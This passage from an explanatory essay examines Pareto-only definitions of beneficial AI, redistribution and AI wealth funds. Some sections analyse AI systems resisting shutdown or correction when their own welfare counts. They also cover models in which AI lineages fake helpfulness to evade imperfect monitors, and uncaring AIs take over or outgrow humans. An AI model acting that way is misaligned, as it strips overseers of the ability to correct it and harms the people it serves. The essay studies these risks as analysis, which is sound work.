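OpenAI relies more on rules. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), a model prioritizes instructions from OpenAI, then developers, then users, within limits that neither developers nor users can remove. OpenAI says its goals of empowering users and preventing serious harm to them or others can conflict. The rules settle many of these conflicts in advance, so the model has fewer to weigh itself.

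Both companies allow ordinary competition. Anthropic, for example, counts building better products among the fair ways to gain power, though a better product usually takes some customers from a rival. Under either document, Ana's assistant could help her write an honest application, and Ben's could help him write his.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants an AI to act like Russell's robot, which leaves its owner to help strangers in greater need. OpenAI allows its models to consider the goal of benefiting humanity when they interpret instructions, but not to pursue it on their own initiative. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and puts many limits on intervening to prevent harms it hasn't been asked to address.

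Under the *Model Spec*, an agent that notices an imminent danger should warn the user and suggest ways to reduce it, but it shouldn't contact outsiders without the user's permission. Anthropic prefers Claude to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action by itself, and for now it wants Claude to basically rule out reporting a user's misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. So an agent following either document would tell Ana about the gas and could refuse to book the fumigation, but it probably wouldn't message Cleo against Ana's wishes. The developers have a reason for this caution, since an agent that misjudges such situations could do a lot of damage by contacting strangers about its users. But if Ana then books the fumigation herself, the agent's refusal doesn't protect Cleo.

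## Does costly self-sacrifice count as beneficial?

Cleo needs a kidney, and Ana decides to give her one. The operation, the weeks of recovery and a small long-term risk lower Ana's welfare by 3 points, and the kidney raises Cleo's by 20. Nobody has pressured Ana, and the gift affects nobody else. Most people would say Ana is clearly doing good, but whether the gift passes a Pareto test depends on what welfare means.

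If Ana's welfare consists of her own health, comfort and enjoyment, she drops from 5 to 2 and the gift doesn't count as beneficial. If it consists of getting whatever she wants, the gift may count, because what she wants most is for Cleo to live. But then Ana is better off and has sacrificed nothing. So anyone who holds the Pareto-only definition must say either that the gift isn't beneficial or that it isn't a sacrifice.

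### Wanting what is worse for you

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that the second answer makes self-sacrifice impossible. His main target was a theory the philosopher Richard Brandt had once held, that the act most in a person's interest is the one they would most want to do, all things considered, if they knew all the facts. Self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the person's own interest. But if an act is voluntary, the person most wants to do it, and if they also know the facts, the theory implies that the act is in their interest and so can't be self-sacrifice.

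In Overvold's example, a father of modest means wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college, and he arranges his own death so that his life insurance will pay for it. On this theory, dying was the best thing for him. This would hold even if the father acted from duty, because Overvold uses "want" for any motive.

He solves this by counting only desires for things that couldn't happen unless the person existed. Ana's wish to be free of pain counts because it can't come true without her, but her wish that Cleo live doesn't, because Cleo could live in a world without Ana. The gift then lowers Ana's welfare by 3 again, less any joy she takes in Cleo's recovery. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt found this restriction counterintuitive and rejected desire theories altogether, although he had earlier accepted Overvold's criticism.

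Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, also dislikes the restriction, since people's lives seem to go better when their children or their team do well. He thinks a desire theory can do without it. The theory can rank lives by adding up the desires each would satisfy and subtracting those it would frustrate, rather than by which life the person prefers when choosing. The father prefers the life that ends early, but if he had lived, he would have got over his guilt about the college fees and satisfied many more desires, so he gives up a better life for a worse one. Similarly, the gift might satisfy a wish of Ana's worth 4 and frustrate later wishes worth 7, such as going back to mountaineering, which would leave her 3 worse off even though she knew the consequences when she chose it.

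A harder case for Heathwood is Alice, who spends Friday night at a soup kitchen when she could be out dancing. If throughout the evening she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco, she seems to get more of what she wants by staying. Heathwood replies that the comparison should instead include the desires Alice would have had at the disco, with the music playing, which might have been stronger than any she had at the soup kitchen.

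If Heathwood is right, desire theories survive Overvold's argument, but this doesn't help the Pareto-only definition. Heathwood's version of the theory makes real sacrifices possible, and the definition counts none of them as beneficial.

### Sympathy and commitment

Three years before Overvold, Sen attacked a similar assumption in economics. His 1977 essay *Rational fools* uses the term "definitional egoism" for treating anyone who chooses consistently as if they were pursuing their own interest. Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because their suffering lowers your own welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives his example of commitment, in which the news doesn't make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and will act to stop it.

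Sympathy can turn a gift into a win-win exchange. Suppose Ana's welfare rises by *k* points for every point Cleo gains, so the gift changes Ana's welfare by −3 + 20*k*. She breaks even when *k* is 0.15. If *k* is 0.2, she gains 1 point and the gift passes the test. If *k* is 0.1, she loses 1 point and the gift fails, although she still feels some sympathy.

Now suppose Ben gives a kidney to another patient, who also gains 20. Ben has little feeling for the patient, but he thinks that someone with two healthy kidneys ought to help. His *k* is 0, so he loses 3. Although the two patients benefit equally, a Pareto-only definition counts Ana's gift as beneficial if her *k* is 0.2 but doesn't count Ben's, because only Ana gains from giving.

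Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for choosing, not in the welfare they expect. On that reading, Ben might give from commitment and still end up better off, say because the patient becomes a close friend. His gift would then meet the Pareto definition, but only because it happened to leave him no worse off overall.

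### Doing more than duty requires

Moral philosophers traditionally sorted actions into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. In 1958 J. O. Urmson objected that this leaves no place for a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. Nobody could have demanded this of him, but "permitted" is far too weak a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes such actions as good to do but not bad to omit. A wider definition also includes small favours and acts of politeness.

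A Pareto-only definition gets this category nearly backwards. Holding a door open can pass the test if it leaves the helper no worse off. The soldier's act fails because he dies, however many people he saved. Since the definition doesn't count heroic acts as beneficial, it can't rank them as especially good.

Some people reject Urmson's category. In *Saints and Heroes*, which shares its title with Urmson's article, Pybus (1982) argues that the actions Urmson describes belong within the traditional classification. Luther and Calvin had attacked the older Catholic idea of merit beyond duty because they believed no one can do even all that God requires. They considered martyrdom strictly a duty. But they disagreed with the Catholics about whether people *must* make such sacrifices, and a religious duty to do something is hardly a reason to deny that it does good.

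Someone could defend the definition by treating "beneficial" as a technical term for what an AI should aim at, with no bearing on how we judge heroes. This defense has some merit, because an AI that simply added up welfare would count a possible gain of 17 points from every healthy person who still had two kidneys, and it might pressure them all to donate. But a rule against pressuring people would prevent that without requiring anyone to deny that Ana's gift did good.

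### One kind of behaviour out of four

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton published work on how natural selection could favour animals that help others at their own expense. His approach leads to four kinds of social behaviour, depending on whether the actor and the other animal each end up with more or fewer offspring.

| | The other gains | The other loses |
|---|---|---|
| The actor gains | mutual benefit | selfishness |
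| The actor loses | altruism | spite |

A win-win definition covers mutual benefit and excludes the other three kinds. If we apply the same table to welfare, Ana's gift is altruism, price fixing is selfishness, and paying to have a neighbour's roses poisoned is spite. All three fail the Pareto test, and the test can't rank any of them above the others.

Under Hamilton's rule, altruism can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene by descent. If the kidney's costs and benefits were numbers of offspring, *r* would have to exceed 3/20 = 0.15. Full siblings (0.5) and half-siblings (0.25) would qualify, but first cousins (0.125) would not.

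This is the same break-even value as for Ana's sympathy, because both calculations multiply the recipient's gain by a weight and compare the result with the helper's loss. But while Ana herself ends up better off if *k* is above 0.15, an *r* above 0.15 means that the gene for helping becomes more common, even though the animal that helped still has fewer offspring of its own. Hamilton's rule therefore explains why self-sacrificing help exists, but doesn't make it beneficial to the helper.

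### Helping a user who chooses to lose

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to find a transplant centre, explain the risks and plan her time off work. If the assistant is forbidden to do anything that fails the Pareto test, it has to refuse. If it uses the test only to decide which actions count as beneficial, it can help when she asks. But if it suggests only actions that pass, it won't tell Cleo's brother that living people can donate kidneys.

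A designer might solve this by ignoring losses that people have freely accepted. Ana's gift would then pass, and taking her kidney without her consent would still fail, although both change the total by the same 17 points. This rule is attractive, but it no longer tests whether anyone ends up worse off. It also requires the assistant to judge whether Ana understands the risks and whether her family is pressuring her.

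Consent alone is also too permissive, since it would let an AI help Overvold's father. Most people would want the AI to try to keep him alive. A designer could add a welfare floor, so that the AI would not help reduce anyone's welfare below a set level, even with their consent. Setting the floor means deciding how much people may give up for others with an AI's help. A Pareto test doesn't provide that limit, because it treats every loss alike.

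### When the AI is the one that loses

An AI might also be made worse off. Suppose an AI gives bad medical advice because of a fault, and its operator wants to shut it down and replace it. The replacement would raise its users' total welfare by 1,000 points. If the AI has welfare, and being shut down lowers it by 1 point, the replacement fails a Pareto test that counts the AI.

As in the river example, whether accepting shutdown is beneficial depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a future in which the AI keeps running, accepting shutdown leaves the AI worse off and so isn't beneficial. If the baseline is a future in which the operator has replaced the AI, accepting shutdown changes nothing, and resisting isn't beneficial because the users lose 1,000 points. A developer who counts the AI's welfare and uses the first baseline therefore lets the AI block its own correction.

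Leaving the AI out of the test removes the veto. But if AI systems have welfare, leaving them out is open to the same objection as leaving out Cleo. The developer could instead weigh the AI's 1 point against the users' 1,000 and go ahead with the replacement, but that means giving up the Pareto-only definition.

Training the AI to want, above all, whatever correction its operator thinks best would avoid the conflict only if the training succeeded. On the theory Overvold attacked, an AI with that desire would lose nothing by being shut down, just as Ana loses nothing by giving away a kidney. But if the AI picked up some other goal by mistake, it would stand to lose from correction in exactly the cases where people most need to correct it.

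### An AI population that gains by helping

Two papers from November 2026 study whether AI would keep benefiting humans if doing so had to benefit the AI too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems as a population under natural selection. A lineage is a set of AI copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either puts all its resources into producing more copies or spends a fraction *c* of them on a service to humans. Sometimes a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and the copies need someone to restore them.

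The next table takes its numbers from one of Lo and Zhao's simulations. Failures occur in 5% of cycles, helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and humans restore only the copies that helped. The AI can't restore itself. The middle columns show how many copies each copy leaves to the next cycle.

| Share of copies that help | Normal cycle | After a failure | Average | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
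| None | 2.0 | 0 | 1.90 | dies out at the first failure |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 78% |
| All | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 75% |

Helping lowers the average number of copies but protects the lineage against failures. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure and then disappears. A lineage does best in the long run when half its copies help. In Hamilton's terms, helping looks like altruism over a single normal cycle and like mutual benefit over many cycles.

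Lo and Zhao's main theorem gives the share of helpful copies that selection favours. If humans restore copies but offer no other rewards, the share is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*h*/*r*,

or zero if this is negative and one if it is above one. Here *p* is the chance of a failure. The accuracy of human targeting, *s*, is the chance that humans restore a copy that helped, and they restore one that didn't with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between these chances is *r* = 2*s* − 1, and *h* is the AI's ability to restore itself as a fraction of the humans' ability to restore it.

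With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the formula gives 0.05/0.10, or half. If *s* falls to 0.9, the share drops to 38%, because some unhelpful copies get restored anyway. If the AI can also restore itself 30% as well as humans can, the share falls to 2.5%. (When humans also reward helpful copies in normal cycles, by a fraction *B* of a copy's usual output, selection favours helping all the time if *rB* ≥ *c*. Lo and Zhao point out the resemblance to Hamilton's rule.)

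The incentive to help can therefore disappear if AI lineages develop their own means of recovery, or become so numerous that humans can't restore many of them. It can also disappear if people stop checking which systems deserve help, which may happen because checking takes effort and those who don't check still share the benefits. Even if AIs remain somewhat helpful, the human population in the model eventually shrinks towards zero if the AI population can outgrow humans without their support and the favoured share is below the level humans need. An AI population that depends entirely on humans for restoration can't drive them to zero, because it collapses as the human population falls.

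Punishing unhelpful AI has limits too. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misjudge a tenth of the copies, and penalties favour genuine helpfulness only if they cut a copy's reproduction by between about 12% and 56%. Weaker penalties leave unhelpfulness advantageous, while stronger ones make faking helpfulness the best strategy, because genuinely helpful copies suffer too much from mistaken penalties. Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, since the real values are hard to estimate. Their model of humans is also very simple. It gives each person a fixed, inherited tendency to check AI behaviour or not, whereas real societies can change their institutions.

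### A bargain that leaves humans poorer

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks a similar question using bargaining theory. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans had all of it before the AI existed, but the AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so suppose they now need only a quarter of it to be as well off as before. Without human labour and infrastructure, the AI would produce only a fraction θ of what it could with them.

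An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources, since that is all their cooperation is worth to it. If θ is 0.6, it would give up as much as 40%, so some division leaves both sides better off than they would be alone. If θ is 0.8, it would give up at most 20%, which is less than humans need. The AI's capability doesn't change these limits, because it raises what the AI can produce with and without humans in the same proportion.

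Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and by then humans may have lost land, energy or materials to the AI. Suppose humans scored 0.63 before the AI existed and would score 0.32 if the talks failed. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and needs to leave humans only a tenth of the resources to keep them working, they end up with about 0.33. That is a Pareto improvement over failed talks, but only about half of the humans' original score.

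Once the AI can do everything without humans, and humans can't threaten it with serious losses, humans keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents care as a weight α between 0 and 1 on human welfare, with the rest on the AI's own goal. When humans need a quarter of the resources, α has to be at least 0.28 if the AI gets 1 unit of its goal from using all the resources, 0.80 if it gets 10, and 0.98 if it gets 100. These figures depend on the units used for the human and AI payoffs. The required α approaches 1 only if the AI's appetite for resources keeps growing faster than human needs shrink, an assumption Mohseni states.

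In what Mohseni calls a "care mutualism", every resource the AI gives humans reduces what it achieves for its own goal, and the AI gains only because its payoff also includes human welfare. This is what Sen calls sympathy. The model doesn't include an AI that acts from commitment, which would protect humans even when doing so lowered its total payoff, including the part that comes from human welfare.

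Caring about humans also leaves AI systems with fewer resources. Suppose caring systems give a quarter of their resources to humans, uncaring ones give nothing, and systems spread in proportion to what they keep. The uncaring ones take over unless penalties take at least a quarter of their resources on average. If monitors catch 40% of them and take half the resources of each one caught, the average loss is only 20%, so the uncaring systems still take over.

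An AI with a modest goal may have little reason to harm people if satisfying them takes few resources. Mohseni accepts this for humans who want only things to consume. But humans may also want to be able to correct the AI, and then they need it to care about them even if its goal is modest. Suppose they value control as much as consumption, no amount of extra consumption would make up for losing all control, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. If the AI's goal is fully satisfied and humans would use their control to correct it 10% of the time, α (how much the AI cares about them) has to be at least 0.17 for them to be better off than before. If they would correct it half the time, α has to be at least 0.5. The more effective human oversight becomes, the more an AI has to care about people before it will accept correction.

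## Can redistribution count as beneficial?

Unlike Ana's kidney donation, taxes are rarely voluntary. Suppose Ana's income is £90 a day and Cleo's is £10. The government takes £1 a day from Ana and spends it on medicine Cleo needs to stay alive. If Ana would rather have kept the money, she is worse off, so the transfer fails the Pareto test no matter how much Cleo gains.

The old utilitarian argument for redistribution rests on comparing one person's gain with another's loss. If welfare is the natural logarithm of income, moving £1 from Ana to Cleo lowers Ana's welfare by 0.011 points and raises Cleo's by 0.095, more than eight times as much. Economists who wanted to avoid that comparison have looked for other ways to justify redistribution.

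### When the rich gain from giving

Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, argued that some redistribution is a Pareto improvement because rich people care about poor people. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt's utility rises when Jeff's income does. A transfer from Mutt to Jeff can then leave both men better off, so calling it an improvement doesn't require comparing their welfare.

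Suppose Ana's utility is ln(her own income) + 0.5 × ln(Cleo's income), while Cleo cares only about her own income.

| Transfer | Ana's income | Cleo's income | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 5.88 |
| 23.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 5.95 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 5.87 |
| 60 | 30 | 70 | 5.53 |

Ana is best off when she loses as much from giving the last pound as she gains from it. For a transfer of *t*, that means 1/(90 − *t*) = 0.5/(10 + *t*), so *t* is 23.3 and the split is 66.7 to 33.3. Each pound up to that point helps both of them. Further pounds help Cleo but hurt Ana, so the Pareto criterion doesn't rank larger transfers against this one.

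An equal split is still a Pareto improvement on the *original* incomes, since it gives Ana 5.87 instead of 5.65. A reform that goes from 90/10 to 50/50 in one step therefore passes the test. If the same reform stops at 66.7/33.3 on the way, its second step fails the test.

The amount of redistribution also depends on Ana's sympathy. If she gives Cleo's term a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, her preferred transfer leaves Cleo with only £20. If the weight is below 1/9, even the first pound fails the test. Cleo starts equally poor in each case, but as Hochman and Rodgers put it, transfers are "entirely a matter of Mutt's volition."

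Even the direction of the transfer depends on who cares about whom. If Cleo cared enough about Ana, and Ana didn't care about Cleo, a gift from the poor woman to the rich one could be a Pareto improvement. Hochman and Rodgers exclude such cases by stipulating that money flows only from higher incomes to lower ones. The restriction is sensible, but it is a judgment about distribution that the Pareto criterion doesn't supply.

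If Ana gains from giving and there are only two people, she can simply hand over the money without being forced. In a large society, she can lose by giving alone but gain from a tax that makes every rich person give. The following example uses a figure from *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution* (Waldmann, 2007). Suppose a million people have Ana's income and a million have Cleo's, and Ana cares about each stranger's welfare 0.00001 times as much as her own. If she gives £1 to one poor person, she loses 0.011 points and gains about 0.000001. If a tax instead takes £1 from every rich person and gives £1 to every poor one, Ana loses the same 0.011, and another 0.11 out of sympathy for her fellow taxpayers, but she gains 0.95 because a million poor people are better off.

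Every rich person in this society would vote for the tax, though none would give alone. Each would be even happier if everyone else paid and they kept their own pound, so a voluntary scheme tends to collapse. Hochman and Rodgers think people in this position choose to compel themselves, as they do when they vote for taxes to fund other things that benefit everybody.

They also worked out what such taxes might look like. Suppose five people have incomes of $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $5,000, and each wants to give every poorer person 5% of the gap between their incomes. The poorest ends up with $500 more and the richest with $500 less, and the tax rate on each extra dollar rises from 5% to 20%. This would justify progressive taxation without interpersonal comparisons. The American system of 1960 didn't fit this pattern. Families with less than $2,000 a year received an average of $441 more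 in benefits than they paid in taxes, while those just above them received $1,110 more.

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same tastes. Hochman and Rodgers concede in a footnote that a real tax would also fall on rich people who don't care about the poor, and even one such person would make the tax fail the Pareto test. Exempting such people would give everyone a reason to claim indifference. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the theory, Buchanan at first made a broader case for redistribution than Hochman and Rodgers did, but he had largely rejected the approach by the mid-1970s.

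Waldmann describes another case, which doesn't depend on sympathy. Suppose employers pay £100 to people with a degree and £40 to people without one, and the degree teaches nothing but shows that its holder is able. To deter less able people, it must demand effort that they would value at £60 or more. Able people find it half as hard, so they end up with the equivalent of £100 − £30 = £70. There are two able people for every less able one, so a £10 tax on each degree holder pays for a £20 subsidy to each low earner. This narrows the income gap to £30, so a degree half as demanding is enough to deter the less able. They now get £60 instead of £40, and able people get £90 − £15 = £75 instead of £70. Everyone gains, because able people save more in pointless effort than they lose in tax. How much real redistribution could count as a Pareto improvement for this reason depends on how much of education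 is only signalling.

### Choosing the distribution and leaving the rest to markets

According to the second welfare theorem in economics, any Pareto-efficient allocation can arise from competitive trade if the government first gives everyone a suitable starting income. The theorem requires some assumptions, including that production has no economies of scale. Under these assumptions, a government that wants more equality can redistribute income and let people trade, without having to fix prices or ration goods.

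The redistribution has to use lump-sum taxes, meaning taxes whose size doesn't depend on anything the taxpayer does. An income tax doesn't qualify, because people can pay less by working less. A fixed charge per person comes closer, but people can still avoid it. The textbook chapter *Optimality and Comparability* cites the British poll tax of the late 1980s, which perhaps a million people avoided by keeping their names off official registers. An equal charge on everyone also doesn't reduce inequality. To redistribute, the government has to charge people according to their ability to earn, which they know better than the government does.

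The chapter uses a model by the economist James Mirrlees to illustrate the problem. Suppose Ana produces 2 units of goods an hour and Ben produces 1, and each person's utility is ln(consumption) − 0.0125 × (hours worked)². Total utility is highest when Ana works eight hours and Ben four, and each consumes 10 of the 20 units they produce. The government can achieve this by taking 6 units from Ana and giving them to Ben. But if it can't observe ability, Ana can pretend to be only as productive as Ben. She then produces 4 units in two hours, collects the subsidy of 6, and still consumes 10, but nobody is left to fund the subsidies.

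The economist Peter Hammond proved a general version of this result. In a large economy where the government can't observe the relevant characteristics, the ideal lump-sum taxes always give somebody a reason to misrepresent themselves. Real governments therefore tax income and spending, which discourages some work and trade. *Optimality and Comparability* concludes that the second welfare theorem is of "very limited practical relevance."

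Even with perfect information, redistribution wouldn't count as beneficial under the Pareto-only definition. An AI might estimate Ana's ability accurately enough to set the right tax, but she would still be 6 units poorer after paying it. The theorem shows that a government can reach an efficient outcome from whichever distribution it chooses, but not which distribution it should choose or that moving to it would leave nobody worse off.

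### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Kaldor wanted economists to be able to recommend reforms such as Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* notes that even the case for free trade fails a strict Pareto test, and quotes Hicks's fear that so much caution might lead to "the euthanasia of our science." The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners *could* fully compensate the losers and still be better off. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes Kaldor as saying that it is "a political question" whether the landowners should actually be compensated.

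Suppose Ana's company buys an AI system that does Cleo's job. Ana's income rises from 90 to 120 and Cleo's falls from 10 to 0. Ana could pay Cleo 15, which would leave them with 105 and 15. If she pays, the change is a Pareto improvement, and a Pareto-only definition already counts it as beneficial. If she doesn't, the change still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but Cleo is left with no income.

The Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't support redistribution from rich to poor either. If a tax takes 20 from Ana and gives it to Cleo, Cleo can compensate Ana only by handing all of it back. If collecting the tax uses up even 1 of the 20, Cleo can't fully compensate Ana from what she receives. So this tax fails the test even though it helps Cleo, while a change that ruins her can pass without anyone compensating her.

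In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that the test could also give contradictory results. Suppose one policy yields more wine and another more bread. The table shows Ana's and Ben's utilities under each policy, and the utilities they could have if that policy's goods were redistributed.

| Policy | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| More wine | 5 | 3 |
| More wine, after redistribution | 3.2 | 5.5 |
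| More bread | 3 | 5 |
| More bread, after redistribution | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Moving from wine to bread passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Ana drops from 5 to 3, but Ben could give her enough bread and wine to bring them to (5.5, 3.2), which is better for both than (5, 3). Moving back also passes, because redistributing the goods under the wine policy could produce (3.2, 5.5), which both prefer to (3, 5). Each policy is therefore better than the other by this test.

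This can happen if Ben is especially fond of wine and Ana of bread. The wine policy produces the goods that would benefit Ben most but leaves Ana with the larger share, and the bread policy does the opposite. The imagined redistribution corrects this mismatch, so each policy looks better with ideal compensation than the other does without it.

Scitovsky proposed requiring that the change pass the test and the reverse change fail it. Under this stricter test, neither policy counts as better. But it approves a move from (5, 3) to (5.5, 3.2), even though (5.5, 3.2) and (3, 5) come from the same bread policy. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that one policy is better only if it can do better than the other however people share out the goods. This removes the contradiction but leaves many policies unranked, including these two.

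*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* notes that lawyers and philosophers have used such reversals to attack the practice of adding up a project's benefits and costs in money. Reversals don't arise if relative prices stay the same, and the New Palgrave entry describes this as the standard assumption in benefit-cost studies. The assumption is more reasonable for a new bridge than for AI that changes what people's labour is worth.

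### Sharing the wealth from AI

Growth on the scale Drexler imagines could pay for compensating everyone who would otherwise lose from AI, but somebody still has to make sure they get the money.

The Asilomar principles, guidelines that AI researchers drew up in 2017, include the aim that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" (Conn, 2018, *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*). This aim is weaker than a no-losers test, because AI could benefit as many people as possible and still hurt some. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn he worried that such reasoning could justify severe harm to a small group.

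OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a nationally managed public wealth fund that AI companies would help to finance, as Fortune (2026) reported. It also suggests higher taxes on corporate income, on capital gains at the top, and perhaps on automated labour, as quoted in another Fortune article (2026). OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory". The taxes would make some investors worse off, at least at first.

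A gift of shares looks more promising, though it comes at the expense of the company's existing owners. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes talks in which OpenAI reportedly offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to such a fund. Owners left with 95% of OpenAI would break even only if the gift made the company at least 5.3% more valuable.

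Giving a 5% stake to a sovereign wealth fund might benefit a company's shareholders by improving its relations with the government. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. If the gift led to weaker rules, shareholders might gain, but the people whom stricter rules would have protected might lose. And a company that gives up 5% because it fears losing half may prefer the smaller loss but be no better off than it is today.

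In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The public's voting shares would also let a commission block company decisions that hurt people.

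The tax takes from shareholders. Suppose Ana owns $100,000 of AI stock and the tax leaves her with $50,000. If the price later quadruples, she has $200,000, which is more than she had before the tax but half of what she would have had without it. So the tax fails the test on the day the government collects it, and it also fails later if the baseline is the future without the tax. It may pass if the baseline is Ana's wealth before the tax and the test is applied after several years of growth.

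Small shareholders might gain much sooner. If AI stock also pays its owners 5% a year, someone with $10,000 of it loses half their shares, which paid $250 a year, but receives $1,000 a year from the fund. On these figures, anyone with less than about $40,000 of the stock gains income.

Sanders also disputes the baseline. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that the public should "reclaim" it. If the public was entitled to half the stock all along, the shareholders lose only what they should never have had. This is the same problem of unjust baselines that arose with slavery and the polluted river. The public's contribution could justify a claim to some of the stock without showing that the right share is half.

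The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that the Asilomar principle is a declaration, made "in advance, before we know who really has it," that advanced AI is not a private good. If the government announces a public claim early, fewer people lose, because anyone who buys shares afterwards pays less for them. People who already own shares at the time of the announcement would still lose.

Other politicians and commentators want the public to own part of the industry. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump favours making Americans partners in AI companies. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a British National AI Dividend Fund, and *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks. A fund that buys shares at the market price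 takes nothing from their owners, but somebody has to supply the money. If taxpayers do, some may die before the fund pays out, or pay in more than they get back.

An equal dividend would not necessarily compensate the people AI harms. If Cleo loses a job that paid $40,000 a year and receives a dividend of $1,000 a year, she is still $39,000 a year short. To compensate everyone fully, the government would have to find out who had lost and how much, and people would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. The dividend does leave Cleo $1,000 a year better off than she would be without it.

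### Equality, priority and property

The arguments so far try to make redistribution compatible with the Pareto test. But most people who support redistribution think a large gain for Cleo can justify a small loss for Ana. Some also think inequality is bad in itself, a view that faces a well-known objection.

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a misfortune that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level. If inequality is bad in itself, the misfortune is an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody. By the same reasoning, if some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be better in one way. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

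Egalitarians can reply that such a change is better in one respect but much worse overall. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this, and holds that a situation can be better without being better for anyone. But a government that gives equality too much weight can do terrible things. *Optimality and Comparability* cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed an estimated two million people in Cambodia while trying to eliminate inequalities of class, money, education and religion.

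The levelling-down objection supports the Pareto principle, because restoring people's sight would benefit them and hurt nobody. But it doesn't support the Pareto-only definition, because blinding people benefits no one, whereas a tax that pays for Cleo's medicine saves her life.

Parfit described a view, now usually called prioritarianism, that avoids the objection. On this view, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Cleo's priority depends on how badly off she is in absolute terms, not on how far she is behind Ana. One simple version adds up the square roots of people's welfare. The numbers for Ana and Cleo in the table are welfare, not income, so they already account for a pound doing more for a poor person.

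| Situation | Ana | Cleo | Total welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 | 10 | 100 | 12.65 |
| Levelling down | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.32 |
| Transfer with some waste | 70 | 25 | 95 | 13.37 |

Levelling down lowers the score and isn't better in any respect. The transfer raises the score although Ana loses 20 and Cleo gains only 15. At the starting point, a small benefit to Cleo counts three times as much as an equal benefit to Ana. The view satisfies the Pareto principle, since raising anyone's welfare raises the score, and it also ranks changes that make someone worse off. But it requires interpersonal comparisons, and someone has to choose how much priority to give the worse-off, since using square roots is only one way to set it.

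Robert Nozick objected to forced transfers on different grounds. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked readers to start from whatever distribution of wealth they think is just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Each spectator prefers the game to the quarter, and nobody else loses anything they were entitled to. To maintain the original distribution, the government would have to forbid such exchanges or keep taking money from Chamberlain. Nozick thought taxing people's earnings was "on a par with forced labor."

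Nozick cared more about whether people consent to give up what they own than about whether they end up worse off, so he was not defending a Pareto-only definition. A shopkeeper who loses customers to an honest rival is worse off, but nobody has violated his rights. Conversely, Hochman and Rodgers's tax takes money from people who haven't individually agreed to pay it, so Nozick could object to it even if everyone gained. He also accepted that past injustice in how people acquired their property can justify redistribution. If AI companies had wrongly taken the work they used to train their models, that principle might support some of what Sanders wants.

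Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel replied to arguments like Nozick's in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Ana's pre-tax income depends on courts, property law and other institutions that taxes pay for, so it is hard to treat that income as what she would own if the government left her alone. Many people would add that even if Ana has a right to her pound, that right doesn't outweigh Cleo's life.

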